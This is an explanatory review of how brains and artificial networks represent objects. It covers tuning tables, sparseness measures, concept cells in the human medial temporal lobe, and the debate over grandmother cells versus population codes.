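# Single neurons, population codes and representational similarity analysis in the study of object representation

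## How responses to objects are recorded and described

Object representation is how activity in a brain or an artificial neural network carries information about the things in view. Some researchers study which objects make a single neuron fire and how narrowly it responds. Others hold that an object corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, called a population code, in which any one neuron's response may mean little by itself. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) grew out of work on such patterns. It measures how much a brain's responses to different objects differ from one another, then compares those differences with the ones found in other brains or in computer models.

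### The visual pathway

In monkeys and humans, signals from the retina pass through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain. From V1, a series of areas called the ventral stream runs forward through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), in the temporal lobe. Neurons respond to increasingly complex features along the way. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* gives the usual outline, in which V1 neurons respond to edges at a particular tilt in a small part of the image, many V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons can respond to complex shapes over a larger area. According to *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, this hierarchical picture rests mainly on research in non-human primates and remains in dispute beyond the early visual areas.

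Recognising objects is hard because a car seen from the front, from the side, in shadow or at a distance produces a different pattern on the retina each time, and the viewer still has to recognise it as a car. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, report that primates do this in under 200 milliseconds, and they review the evidence that IT is involved. Damage to IT can impair a monkey's ability to tell complex objects apart while leaving the rest of its sight intact, though the deficits are not always severe and some studies found none. Artificially stimulating IT neurons biases what a monkey reports seeing.

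### Recording from neurons, voxels and artificial units

The most direct way to measure a neuron's activity is with an electrode, a fine wire or silicon probe that detects spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal to other cells. The experimenter shows an image and counts the spikes in a short window afterwards. Because the count varies from one showing to the next, the experimenter repeats the procedure and takes the average count as the neuron's response to that image.

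For decades most of this work recorded a few neurons at a time, but newer probes can record hundreds. Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, describe a 45-millimetre probe with 4,416 recording sites, of which 384 can be active at once. They placed one probe in each of two face patches, small regions of a monkey's IT where many neurons respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, and showed the animal 96 images. One session yielded 622 single neurons and another 505 signals that each mixed the spikes of several cells. They estimate that collecting the same data with single wires would have taken about two years.

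The instrument also affects which neurons are recorded. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports a lower share of face-selective cells in the face patches with probes of the same type than earlier studies found with single electrodes. This is probably because a dense probe picks up many neighbouring neurons, including small ones that a single wire tends to miss. Estimates of how many IT neurons are selective therefore depend partly on how the neurons were sampled.

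Researchers can seldom put electrodes in a healthy human brain, so most human data come from functional MRI. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds, and it records one signal for each voxel, a small block of tissue. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed up to about 10,000 photographs three times in a scanner with 1.8-millimetre voxels. This resolution is high for functional MRI but much lower than an electrode's.

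A voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* discusses this pooling in V1, where neurons that prefer the same edge orientation sit together in columns. A voxel 2.5 millimetres across covers around 25 columns, whose different preferences largely cancel out. V1 voxels still respond differently to differently tilted stripes, but a model whose parts have no orientation tuning can explain this. A voxel's selectivity is therefore weak evidence about the selectivity of its neurons.

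Artificial neural networks pose none of these measurement problems, because a researcher can read the exact output of every artificial neuron for any number of images. In a network for recognising images, these neurons, or units, are arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a simple non-linear function to it. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs of the last layer identify the objects correctly. In this report, "unit" means either an artificial neuron or a biological one.

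### One table, read by column and by row

To illustrate the basic terms, suppose an experimenter records three neurons while a monkey looks at four images and enters each neuron's average spike count for each image in a table.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Face 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| House | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each column gives the tuning of one neuron, that is, how its average response depends on the stimulus. Neuron 1 responds only to the two faces. Neuron 2 responds most strongly to the house and half as strongly to face 2. Neuron 3 responds only to the car. Selectivity is the degree to which a unit responds to some stimuli and not to others, so neuron 3 is the most selective of the three. Four images are too few to determine whether it would also respond to a bus or a shoe.

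Researchers first worked out tuning for properties simpler than object identity. Many V1 neurons fire most to an edge at one orientation and progressively less as the edge tilts away from it, which gives a bell-shaped tuning curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that such a neuron responds equally to edges tilted ten degrees to the left and ten degrees to the right of its preferred orientation. A second neuron with a different preference distinguishes the two. Neuron 1 in the table has a similar limitation, since its response of 4 indicates that the object is a face but not which face it is.

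Each row gives the response pattern to one image. With three neurons, the pattern is a list of three numbers, which can serve as coordinates in a space with one axis per neuron. Face 1 is the point (4, 0, 0), and face 2 is (4, 2, 0), two units away along the second axis. The house and the car lie farther away. A recording of 600 neurons gives a space with 600 axes, which can't be visualized, but the distances between points are calculated in the same way. RSA starts from these distances.

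The table can also show how measuring with voxels changes the data. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* treats a voxel's signal as a weighted average of the neural activity in and around it. A voxel that averaged the three neurons equally would give 2 for face 2 and about 1.3 for each of the other images, making those three indistinguishable. If half of its signal came from neuron 1 and a quarter from each of the others, it would give 2 for face 1, 2.5 for face 2, and 1 for both the house and the car. This would separate the faces from the other two images, but not the house from the car. Analyses of patterns across voxels depend on such uneven weighting.

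### Linear readout

A later stage of the brain receives spikes from many neurons and has to reach a decision. The simplest plausible way to do so is a linear readout, which multiplies each neuron's response by a weight, adds up the results, and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. DiCarlo and colleagues liken this to a higher-order neuron that receives input from the whole population.

A readout of the table needs only neuron 1 and a threshold of 2 to separate the faces from the house and the car. Isolating face 2 takes both neurons, because neuron 1 responds equally to both faces and neuron 2 responds more to the house than to face 2. The sum of the two responses is 6 for face 2, 4 for face 1, 4 for the house and 0 for the car, so a threshold of 5 isolates face 2. A readout can also isolate face 1 by giving neuron 2 a negative weight, since neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is 4 for face 1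 and at most 2 for the other images.

When experimenters apply the same operation to their recordings, they call it a linear decoder. They fit the weights on one part of the data and test them on another. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain why a successful test can mean less than it seems to. A decoder that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog would succeed with signals from the retina, because any two different pictures produce different patterns there. To show that an area separates cats from dogs as categories, the experimenter has to test the decoder on cats and dogs that were not used to fit it. The fitted weights can also mislead. A voxel that carries no information about the stimulus may still receive a large weight if its noise resembles the noise in an informative voxel, because subtracting it then makes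 the informative voxel's signal less noisy.

*Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* summarises earlier findings that a linear decoder can recover object identity from firing patterns across inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and that these patterns account quantitatively for how well primates tell objects apart.

### A working definition of representation

Most neuroscientists use the word "representation" without a settled theory. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* collected definitions from researchers. All but one of the definitions required some neural activity and something in the environment that it relates to, and the researchers broadly agreed that a general theory was missing. The working definition here, until the later discussion of philosophers' theories of content, is that activity represents something if it carries information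 about that thing and later stages of processing use the information. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) set much the same two conditions and add that downstream neurons must be able to read the format.

Carrying information comes in degrees, and Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer two ratios for measuring it. Write *s* for the feature of interest, *r* for the neural response, *H* for the uncertainty about a quantity in bits, and *I*(*s*; *r*) for the information that the two share. Then

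sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)

specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*)

Suppose the four images in the table appear equally often and the responses contain no noise. Whether the image shows a face is then one bit of information. The full response pattern takes four equally likely values, so it carries two bits, one of which is about whether the image shows a face. The pattern therefore has a sensitivity to faces of 1 and a specificity of 1/2, because the other bit distinguishes one face from the other and the house from the car. Neuron 1 alone scores 1 on both measures.

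Whether the brain uses the information is a causal question, and neither ratio measures this. Activity might spill over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the task, and a decoder would still find the information there. Pohl and colleagues regard direct intervention as the strongest evidence of use. Their example comes from the middle temporal area, where neurons respond to motion in particular directions. When experimenters stimulated neurons that preferred one direction, monkeys more often reported seeing motion in that direction.

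### Four questions that the dispute runs together

People often conflate four questions when they argue about single neurons and population codes: which activity carries the information about an object, which part of that activity later stages use, which description predicts the responses best, and which tunings recur across individuals. The invented table is enough to show that the answers can differ.

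Neuron 1 carries the information that an image shows a face. Neurons 2 and 3 together also carry it, though neither responds most strongly to faces. Their summed response is 0 or 2 for the faces and 4 for the house and the car, so a threshold of 3 separates the two groups. Finding a face-selective neuron therefore does not rule out that other neurons together carry the same information. Successful decoding from a whole population also does not show whether one neuron would have been enough.

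Recordings alone cannot show which of these signals the rest of the brain uses. An experimenter would have to silence neuron 1 and see whether the monkey can still tell faces from cars. If it can, later stages can work without that neuron, however sharply tuned it is.

According to *STSBench* (2026), Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects predict the activity of IT neurons well, and later work matched early layers to V1 and later layers to V4 and IT. Such predictions usually model each recorded neuron as a fitted weighted sum of network units. If one unit's response equals neuron 1 plus neuron 2, and another's equals neuron 1 minus neuron 2, half the sum of these two units reproduces neuron 1 exactly, yet the network contains no unit that responds only to faces, as neuron 1 does. Good prediction is therefore poor evidence that the individual units of a model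 and a brain share the same tuning. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that the success of any single model constrains theory very little until researchers have compared it with many rivals.

Kriegeskorte and Wei show that differently tuned sets of neurons can produce the same distances between response patterns, so two monkeys might separate the four images equally well with quite different cells. To find out whether a second monkey has a neuron like neuron 1, an experimenter would have to match neurons across the two brains. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) note in *Representational geometry* that such matching is difficult and generally requires a separate set of data. RSA avoids this step by comparing only distances, so finding similar distances in two animals does not show whether both have a neuron that responds only to faces.

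## Selective neurons, sparse codes and the grandmother cell

Neuron 3 in the invented table responds only to the car. If the brain had a neuron like this for every familiar object, recognising an object would require only one neuron to fire. Neuroscientists use the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one person or object and represents it without any contribution from neurons with different tuning. Few researchers think that such cells exist, but the idea still matters because some recorded neurons come close to fitting this description, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them.

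### From gnostic units to Barlow's neuron doctrine

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed the idea in 1967. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces his proposal to three lines of work. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that neurons at successive early stages of vision respond to increasingly specific patterns and tolerate larger changes in the pattern's position on the retina. Karl Pribram and his students had shown that damage to IT impairs visual learning in monkeys. Konorski also knew of patients with agnosia, who lose the ability to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, after brain damage.

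Konorski extended the hierarchy upwards to "gnostic units", neurons that each respond to one complete percept such as a face, a hand or a place. He proposed that units for the same category sit together in one area, so damage there would remove recognition of that category and spare the rest. Within a few years Gross and his colleagues reported IT neurons that respond selectively to hands and faces, and Konorski took this as confirmation. However, most face-selective neurons are not grandmother cells in the strict sense, because they also fire, more weakly, to various other faces.

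The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT in about 1969. A fictional neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother, however she appears, and removes them all. The patient still understands what a mother is but no longer has any concept of his own. The surgeon then turns to grandmother cells. The neurons in the story are interchangeable, and Gross's definition likewise allows many grandmother cells for one grandmother, provided they have the same response properties. This redundancy weakens a common objection, repeated by Rolls (2017) in *Cortical coding*, that the death of one neuron could erase the representation.

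Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, gave single neurons nearly as large a role without accepting the grandmother cell. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) he reduced his position to five "dogmas":

1. Explanations of what the nervous system does should look at interactions between individual cells.
2. Sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
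3. Development and experience match the preferred stimuli of neurons to patterns that recur in the world.
4. Perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the very many high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
5. A high firing rate in such a neuron means that its preferred pattern is very probably present.

According to Gross, Barlow thought that no single neuron could carry all the dimensions of a visual percept. William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell as the seat of consciousness in 1890, and Barlow named his neurons "cardinal cells" because cardinals rank below a pope and there are more of them. Barlow's doctrine therefore allows a population code as long as the population is small and each neuron is informative, but its size has to be measured.

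### Selectivity, invariance and sparseness

A selective neuron is not necessarily invariant. Invariance is the degree to which a neuron's response to a person or object stays the same when their appearance changes. A neuron that fires to one photograph of an actress and no other picture is very selective but not invariant. One that fires to every picture of every face is invariant across poses, lighting and individuals, so it is useless for telling one person from another. A grandmother cell would have to be both extremely selective and extremely invariant.

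Population sparseness describes how small a share of units responds to one stimulus, and lifetime sparseness describes how small a share of stimuli drives one unit. If each unit either responds or does not, the average share of units responding to a stimulus must equal the average share of stimuli driving a unit, because both averages count the same responses. The share for a particular stimulus or unit can still differ from that average. The table below shows three ways four neurons might respond to four images.

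| Arrangement | Share of images that drive each neuron | Share of neurons that each image drives |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron responds to a different image | 1/4 for every neuron | 1/4 for every image |
| All four neurons respond to image 1 only | 1/4 for every neuron | All for image 1, none for the others |
| Neuron 1 responds to every image and the rest stay silent | All for neuron 1, none for the others | 1/4 for every image |

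Only the first arrangement could identify all four images, although the neurons in the second are just as selective and the images in the third drive just as few neurons.

Real firing rates are graded, so a count of responses needs a threshold. Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls introduced a measure that avoids one. For a unit with the average firing rate *r*ₛ to stimulus *s*, in a set of *S* stimuli,

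*a* = (Σ *r*ₛ / *S*)² / (Σ *r*ₛ² / *S*)

This is the square of the average response divided by the average of the squared responses. A unit that responds equally to *k* of the *S* stimuli and not at all to the others has *a* = *k*/*S*, so a lower value means a sparser code. In the invented table of the previous section, neurons 1, 2 and 3 score 0.5, 0.45 and 0.25. Neurons 1 and 2 each respond to two images, but neuron 2 responds unequally, which lowers its score. The same formula applied to the three neurons' responses to one image gives population sparseness, which is 0.6 for face 2 and 0.33 for each of the other images. Some papers, including *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, use Vinje and Gallant's rescaled version, which runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all stimuli to 1 for a unit that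 responds to only one.

Rolls reports the measure for 14 IT neurons that he and Martin Tovee tested with 68 images, 23 of faces and 45 of other things. A grandmother cell that responded to only one image would have scored 1/68, or about 0.015. The neurons averaged 0.65, and none scored close to 0.015. One neuron fired most to three faces in profile, less to some other faces, and little or not at all to the remaining images. Rolls concludes that IT uses a distributed code with graded firing rates.

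This figure depends on which neurons and images are included and on how spontaneous firing is treated. IT neurons fire even when no image is present, and when Rolls and Tovee subtracted this spontaneous firing, the average fell to 0.33. They also included only neurons that responded to at least one image in the set, though at least ten times as many responded to none. A neuron that fired equally to all 23 faces and to nothing else would score 0.34 in this experiment but 1 in an experiment that used only faces.

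Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, add that the measure can mislead when a neuron fires weakly to many stimuli and strongly to a few. Suppose a neuron fires once a second to 99 images and 20 times a second to one. The formula gives 0.28, which suggests a broad code, although only one image in the hundred would pass a threshold of 10 spikes a second. Subtracting the background rate of one spike a second lowers the score to 0.01. Estimates for different brain areas are therefore comparable only if researchers used the same definition, kind of images and treatment of background firing.

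### Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe

The neurons that most resemble grandmother cells were recorded in people with epilepsy. When drugs fail, surgeons may implant electrodes for about a week to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips can also record single neurons. The electrodes often lie in the medial temporal lobe, a group of structures that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. This region receives signals from the late stages of the ventral stream and is important for long-term memory.

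Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients in 21 sessions. In a morning session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which the researchers had chosen after asking about the patient's interests. The researchers then identified the pictures that had driven at least one unit. Later that day, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing in those pictures, mixed with others, about 89 pictures in all. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a human face.

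The recordings covered 993 units, 343 of them single neurons and 650 "multi-units" that mixed the spikes of several cells. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its firing exceeded its baseline average by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes. By this criterion, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these units responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures.

To test for invariance, the researchers lowered a response threshold step by step, each time comparing the share of pictures of one person that drove the unit above it with the share of all other pictures that did. The area under the resulting curve is 1 if every picture of the person drives the unit more than any other picture does, and about 0.5 if the unit responds to a random selection of pictures. A unit passed if its area was larger than the areas for 99 random groups of pictures. Fifty-one units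 passed, 38 for a person, 6 for a landmark, 5 for an animal and 2 for food.

Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. One unit in the hippocampus fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. It averaged nearly five spikes to a picture of her alone and was almost silent otherwise. A unit in another patient fired to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other women in the costume. It also fired to her written name, which shares no simple visual feature with her face. Across the experiment, eight units responded both to pictures of a person or thing and to its written name.

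A multi-unit in a third patient responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The response therefore followed what the patient believed the picture showed, which also suggests a role after the image has been interpreted. The timing supports this, since these responses began around 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when object recognition is already complete according to the figures DiCarlo and colleagues give. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. Concept cells are therefore better evidence about how the brain stores and retrieves knowledge of a person than about how it recognises the face.

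Later experiments tested whether the responses also persist when the situation changes. In rodents and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often change their firing when the animal's surroundings or task change, which could keep memories of different occasions separate. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, looked for such changes in nine patients. For each session they picked two people, or in a few cases places, that had activated different neurons in screening, and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator meets Jackie Chan while visiting the Iguazu waterfalls around Christmas. The patients learned the four stories and then retold them when prompted with a picture, repeating the cycle 10 to 15 times.

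Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 distinguished between the two identities while the patients learned the stories. Only one of these also responded differently to the two stories about its preferred person. Of the 22 that Rey and colleagues could analyse during retelling, 16 still distinguished the identities and none distinguished the stories. The other 704 units did not respond selectively to particular stories either. A decoder that used all the units in a session identified the person 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, where chance was 50%.

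Because a non-significant difference can simply mean that an experiment was too small, Rey and colleagues also tested whether the responses to two stories were close enough to count as equal. In at least 95% of cases they were. This strengthens the evidence that these neurons are invariant, but it doesn't show how exclusive they are, because each session used only two identities, chosen because some neuron had responded to them. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* found that when such neurons become active again during sleep after an experience, their activity reflects the content of the events but not their order. Both results fit the proposal that a concept cell supplies the "who" or "what" of a memory and that other activity supplies the rest.

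### Why one response in a hundred pictures does not show a grandmother cell

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Eight of their units responded to two different people. Six of these were multi-units, so each may have combined signals from two neighbouring cells, but the other two were single neurons. When the researchers tested the Jennifer Aniston neuron again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. They also pointed out that half an hour of testing covers only a tiny fraction of what a person knows, so finding an effective picture in that time suggests that each neuron responds to many pictures.

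A response to only one picture in a single session is weak evidence that a neuron is a grandmother cell. Suppose a person knows 20,000 people and things, and a neuron responds to 0.5% of them, which is 100. In a test with 100 pictures chosen at random, the neuron would respond to 0.5 pictures on average. The probability that it responds to none is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The probability that it responds to exactly one is about 30%, and to two or more about 9%. So more than three-quarters of such neurons that respond at all would respond to exactly one picture. Each would look like a grandmother cell but would also respond to about 99 things that were not in the test.

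Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning round to estimate the true sparseness from recordings. They treated each unit as either responding or not, and wrote *a* for the share of all known things that drives it. If every value of *a* from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after *k* responses to *S* pictures the probability density of *a* is

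(*S* + 1) · C(*S*, *k*) · *a*ᵏ · (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *k*)

where C(*S*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures out of *S*. For one response in 100 pictures the curve peaks at 1%, which would mean 200 of the 20,000 things. Because a unit that responds to nothing is also informative, they extended the formula to all the units in a session together. They applied it to 1,425 units from 11 patients.

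With the five-standard-deviation criterion, the average estimate of sparseness was 0.54%. A more lenient criterion gave 1.2%, and Waydo and colleagues settled on a likely range of 0.2% to 1%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, as they assumed, a sparseness of 0.54% means that each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. With about a billion neurons in the two medial temporal lobes, a typical object would activate about five million. The code is therefore very sparse, but far from a one-to-one match between neurons and objects.

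We can test the strict hypothesis with the same figures. If every neuron responded to just one of 20,000 things, an average session with 42 units and 88 pictures should yield about 0.2 responses, but the sessions averaged about eight responsive units. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the patients saw celebrities, landmarks and relatives, and that the brain may assign many more neurons to such familiar things than to others.

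Waydo and colleagues also mention the possibility that these neurons signal that something is recent or familiar, and that the memory system tracks only a few hundred things at a time. Each neuron could then respond to just one or a few of them. That would be much closer to Konorski's idea, although what each neuron responded to would change as the set did.

Their estimate also assumes that all neurons are equally sparse, which their own data give some reason to doubt. If every neuron responded to 0.54% of stimuli, an average session should contain about 16 responsive units, twice as many as the experimenters found, although the predicted number of effective pictures was nearly right. This mismatch would be expected if a minority of neurons produced most of the responses. Magyar and Collins tested the assumption on later recordings from the same region and found that a model with a single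 sparseness for all neurons fits very badly. A model with two groups fits the hippocampus well, with 7% of neurons responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responding to about 0.1%. The small group would produce about two-thirds of all responses in a test of 100 pictures, so the neurons that experimenters describe are far from typical.

In a brain that knows 20,000 things, a neuron that responds to 0.1% of them responds to 20. But the fit assigns one value to all the neurons in the large group, so it cannot establish that each of them responds to that many. Collins and Dezhe Jin had already argued in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (2006) that experiments are so biased against detecting grandmother cells that such cells could exist even if recordings show only distributed codes. An electrode seldom registers a cell that almost never fires. Waydo and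 colleagues accept this point and describe their own figure as an upper limit, because more than a hundred neurons may lie within range of an electrode in the hippocampus and researchers usually identify only one to five of them.

### The exchange over Bowers's defence

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers published *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, the best-known modern defence of the idea. He criticised parallel distributed processing (PDP), a family of network models from the 1980s that use population codes for words and objects, with each unit taking part in many patterns. Supporters of PDP often presented it as the more brain-like way to model the mind. Bowers argued that recordings from single neurons fit localist models better, in which each familiar thing has its own dedicated unit.

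Bowers distinguishes what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. In a localist model of reading, the letters of "blur" strongly activate the unit for "blur" and partly activate the unit for "blue". The "blue" unit responds to both words but codes only for "blue", because only that word activates it enough to cross the threshold for identification. On this view, a neuron's weak response to a second face is not evidence against its being a grandmother cell.

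Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, object that Bowers never defines "codes for". They think the most sensible interpretation concerns where a network stores its knowledge. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored only in the connections of one unit, so deleting that unit would erase it. But an electrode measures activity, and similar activity can arise whether the knowledge is stored in the connections of one unit or many. On this interpretation, finding a highly selective neuron does not show which is the case.

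Bowers also limits the theory to familiar things. Critics often object that the brain has too few neurons to assign one to every possible face or scene. Bowers replies in a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, that nobody ever proposed this. He makes the same complaint about an experiment by Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017), who concluded from recordings in monkeys' face patches that single cells do not encode individual faces. The monkeys had seen photographs of unfamiliar humans, for whom no theory predicts a dedicated cell. *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, by Bowers, Martin and Gale, extends this criticism. The criticism of the test is fair, but it provides no positive evidence for grandmother cells in visual cortex.

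Plaut and McClelland think that the restriction creates a new difficulty. People meet most objects, such as a particular piece of toast, only once and still recognise them. A localist therefore needs units for classes like "toast". But toast comes in many kinds, and however many units the localist adds, some distinction that sometimes matters will lack one. The localist could instead give every remembered piece of toast its own unit and let all of them contribute to recognising the next one, but Plaut and McClelland point out that this would be a distributed representation.

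Bowers answered in 2010 that a person needs a unit only for what that person can identify. One unit at the top of the visual hierarchy might represent tulips in general, while active neurons at lower levels account for how a particular tulip looks. This answer avoids the endless division into classes, but it leaves the appearance of the individual tulip to a population code and reserves dedicated neurons for the final step of identification.

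Bowers also assumes that PDP is committed to dense codes, in which many units respond to each thing and each unit responds to many unrelated things. If so, very selective neurons count against PDP. Plaut and McClelland deny this commitment, arguing that PDP networks learn whatever code suits the task. When similar inputs need similar outputs, a network tends to learn a dense code, which helps it generalise. Recognising faces and words is less systematic, and leads to sparser codes that keep similar items from interfering with one another. Plaut and McClelland also distinguish sparsity, which depends on the share of units that are active, from perplexity, which is how unrelated a unit's preferred stimuli are. A code can be very sparse while each unit still responds to unrelated stimuli. Bowers had anticipated part of this reply, and wrote that if the models do learn sparse codes, a central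 assumption of the approach is false.

The remaining premise is that the recordings favour dedicated neurons. Plaut and McClelland use the example of Young and Yamane (1992), who found one neuron among 850 in the monkey's temporal lobe that responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. The neuron may have responded to a feature that no other face in the set had. The localist also has to explain the other 849 neurons, and if they are said to prefer faces outside the set, the selective neuron might also prefer a face outside it.

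Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in Waydo and colleagues' estimate could all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland show that this fails because the estimate counts distinct things. A neuron devoted to one of the *U* things a person knows has a sparseness of 1/*U*, so a sparseness of 0.2% would mean that the person knew only 500 things.

In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) agree with Bowers that psychological models and neural recordings should be discussed together. But they doubt that it helps to label neurons as grandmother cells, localist units or members of a distributed code, and recommend measuring sparseness instead, because these categories lie along one continuum and real neurons do not fit neatly into them. Different areas may also use different codes, with broad ones in early sensory areas and sparse, invariant ones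 in higher areas.

Their proposal works well for describing recordings, but it does not settle Bowers's question. On his definition, a neuron can respond to a second thing and still code for the first, as long as the second response stays below the threshold that later stages apply. Even two equally strong responses can count as responses to one category, so someone could say that the Aniston neuron codes for the women in *Friends*. No recording can refute a hypothesis that can be adjusted this freely. The neurons that receive the signal apply the threshold, so the hypothesis needs evidence about what those neurons do with the signal.

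### Evidence that the brain uses selective neurons

*Grandmother cells* (2016) reports a search for patients with brain damage who could no longer recognise a single, highly familiar object but could still recognise others. The search found none, and the paper infers that grandmother cells, if they exist, do not cause recognition. The inference is weaker than it sounds, because a stroke destroys cells across a whole area, whereas the surgeon in Lettvin's story removed 18,000 cells one by one. A stroke would rarely remove every neuron for one person while sparing the neurons for everyone else, unless the neurons for that person were clustered together.

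Stimulation more directly tests whether the brain uses the activity of selective neurons. Afraz and colleagues (2006) trained monkeys to judge whether a noisy picture showed a face, and on some trials passed a weak current through a small site in IT. At sites where the neurons preferred faces, the current made the monkeys answer "face" more often. The effect was larger at the more selective sites, so later stages of processing appear to use activity there to detect faces. But a current excites many neurons around the electrode, and the monkeys only had to tell faces from other objects. The experiment therefore shows that the brain uses a cluster of face-selective neurons to judge an object's category. It leaves open whether the brain relies on any one of those neurons, or uses similar neurons to identify an individual.

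Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to lick when they detected a current in the area of cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers, and then made single neurons there fire brief bursts of spikes, one neuron at a time. The rats licked somewhat more often than on trials without stimulation, although the effect was small and varied from neuron to neuron. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* quotes a review that also concludes that small groups of neurons can drive perception and action. One neuron's spikes can thus influence behaviour in an animal trained to detect stimulation. But the rats only had to notice that something had happened, and the experimenters had not chosen the neurons for their response to a particular object, so the result does not show that one neuron's activity is enough for an animal to identify what it is perceiving.

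## Population codes for objects and faces

An object has a population code when a combination of several units' responses shows whether the object is present, but no single unit's response, compared with a threshold, does. The invented table in the first section includes objects with and without a population code. Neuron 3 alone identifies the car, and neuron 2 alone identifies the house, because only the house raises its response above 3. Identifying either of the two faces requires neurons 1 and 2 together.

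Codes range from one unit per object to dense codes, in which up to about half of the units respond to each object. Sparse codes, like that of the concept cells, fall in between. The IT neurons that Rolls and Tovee tested are towards the dense end.

### Capacity, robustness and interference

Suppose each of *n* units is either on or off. With one unit per object, the units can represent *n* objects. If each object turns on exactly *k* units, they can represent C(*n*, *k*) objects, and if every pattern can stand for an object, they can represent 2ⁿ.

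| Code | Patterns with 10 units | Patterns with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| One unit on | 10 | 100 |
| Two units on | 45 | 4,950 |
| Five units on | 252 | About 75 million |
| Any number on | 1,024 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The argument people often make from these numbers against grandmother cells is weaker than it seems. The brain has far more neurons than there are objects a person knows, and Bowers replied that the theory covers only familiar things. Capacity also doesn't favour dense codes over sparse ones, since 100 units with five active at a time already provide more patterns than anyone needs. Real neurons respond variably, so two patterns that differ in only one unit are easy to confuse, and the number of usable patterns is well below 2ⁿ.

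Population codes are also more robust to the loss of units than codes with one unit per object. If each object turns on a random half of 100 units, any two patterns differ in about 50 of them, and still differ in about 45 after ten units are lost. A code with one unit per object needs spare copies for similar protection, and with ten units per object, 100 units could represent only ten objects instead of 100.

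The codes also differ in how well they support generalisation. With one unit per object, the pattern for a cat is as far from the pattern for a dog as from that for a car, so nothing that a later stage learns about cats carries over to dogs. If cats and dogs share active units, a readout that learns to label cats as animals will tend to label dogs as animals too. This overlap is a drawback when cats and dogs need different responses.

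Shared units also make it hard to represent two objects at once. For example, suppose four objects have the patterns 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101. If the first two appear together and their patterns add, all four units are on. The last two together produce the same result, so a later stage can't distinguish the two pairs. Sparse codes make this ambiguity rarer.

In *Object decoding with attention in inferior temporal cortex*, monkeys kept their eyes on a central point while three objects appeared around it, and a decoder read the identity and position of each object from about 200 IT neurons. Before the monkeys attended to any of the objects, the neurons carried much less information about each one than when that object appeared alone. When the monkeys attended to one object, the response pattern moved back towards the pattern for that object alone. Attention therefore reduces the confusion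 between objects, but it favours one object at a time.

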